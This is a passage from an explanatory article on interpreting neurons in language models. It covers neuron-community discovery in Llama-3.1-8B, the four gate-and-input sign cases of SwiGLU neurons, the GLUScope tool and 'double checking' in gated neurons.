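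Subject-verb agreement may be unusually tidy, though. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing the behaviours in advance. They connected neurons that were often important on the same prompts, divided the graph into groups of up to 128 neurons, and tested the groups on 10 million new prompts. A group passed in a set of layers if removing the group changed the model's prediction substantially, but keeping it and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers changed the prediction little.

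One group of six neurons, one in each of six layers, helps the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the model's predicted probabilities by a median divergence of 4.99 nats. When the researchers instead kept these six and four others that are important on most kinds of text, and removed the remaining 86,006 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053 nats. The six neurons largely duplicate one another, since removing any one of them had almost no effect.

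For 10.3% of the prompts, some group passed in at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. The other prompts may depend on larger groups, or on small ones that the method missed. Shilov and colleagues point out that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms, although each run of their method assigns it to only one group. They mention Nick Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising over related patterns, which would make some of those mechanisms more closely related than they look.

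### Neurons with two inputs

Llama differs from the older models in another way that affects how researchers judge its neurons. In a layer with ReLU or GeLU, each neuron takes one reading from the residual stream. In a layer with a gated activation function such as SwiGLU, it takes two, using separate weight vectors. The neuron's activation is

a = Swish(g) · u, where Swish(g) = g · sigmoid(g)

Here g is the gate value and u is the input value. Because u can be negative, so can the activation, in which case the neuron subtracts its outgoing weights from the residual stream instead of adding them. Swish is also slightly negative when g is below zero. The signs of g and u therefore give four cases, as in these examples:

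| Gate value g | Input value u | Swish(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

The first and last rows both have positive activations, but they come from opposite readings and can occur in quite different contexts. A list of the highest activations will mostly contain examples like the first row. The sign of the activation alone only separates the four cases into two pairs, and each pair may still mix different meanings.

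*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows a neuron's examples separately for each combination of gate and input signs. The paper demonstrates it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose outgoing weights promote the word "again". The gate is positive and the input negative on 67.7% of tokens, and the strongest examples of this case usually come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both are negative on 17.34% of tokens, and the strongest examples of this case are places where "again" is a likely next word, such as after "once".

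Activations in this last case never exceed 1.58, while those with both values positive reach 3.48. Someone who looked only at the highest activations would see examples such as "door" and the end of "volcanoes", which have no obvious connection, and would miss the clearest part of the neuron's behaviour. Merging the four cases can make a neuron's behaviour look less coherent than it is, but that doesn't fully explain this neuron, because two of its four cases still have no recognisable pattern after separation.

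Gating can also make neurons more selective. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the weights of neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo. In most neurons, the gate and input weights were nearly perpendicular, so they detect different directions, though both directions can indicate the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses (1, 0) for both sets of weights can respond strongly to any vector whose first coordinate is large and positive, whereas one that uses both directions responds strongly only when both coordinates are large and positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. One such neuron promotes "well" in contexts like "Oh, well". They acknowledge that they chose neurons they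 expected to be interpretable, so their examples don't show how common such clear cases are.

Gated neurons can also multiply their two readings. When g is well above zero, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly the product of the two. Gated layers should therefore rely less on the mixed neurons that an ungated layer uses to approximate a product.

The SoLU study provides little evidence about neurons in current models. Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU only with GeLU, and their finding that about 35% of GeLU neurons seemed interpretable may not hold for SwiGLU. Researchers could test this by dividing each gated neuron's examples by the signs of its gate and input values, then rating the four groups separately, at weak as well as strong activations. Dividing text by almost any property can make each group look more uniform, so they would need a control. Dividing the same examples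 by the signs of another neuron's gate and input values would show how much of the improvement comes from the division alone.
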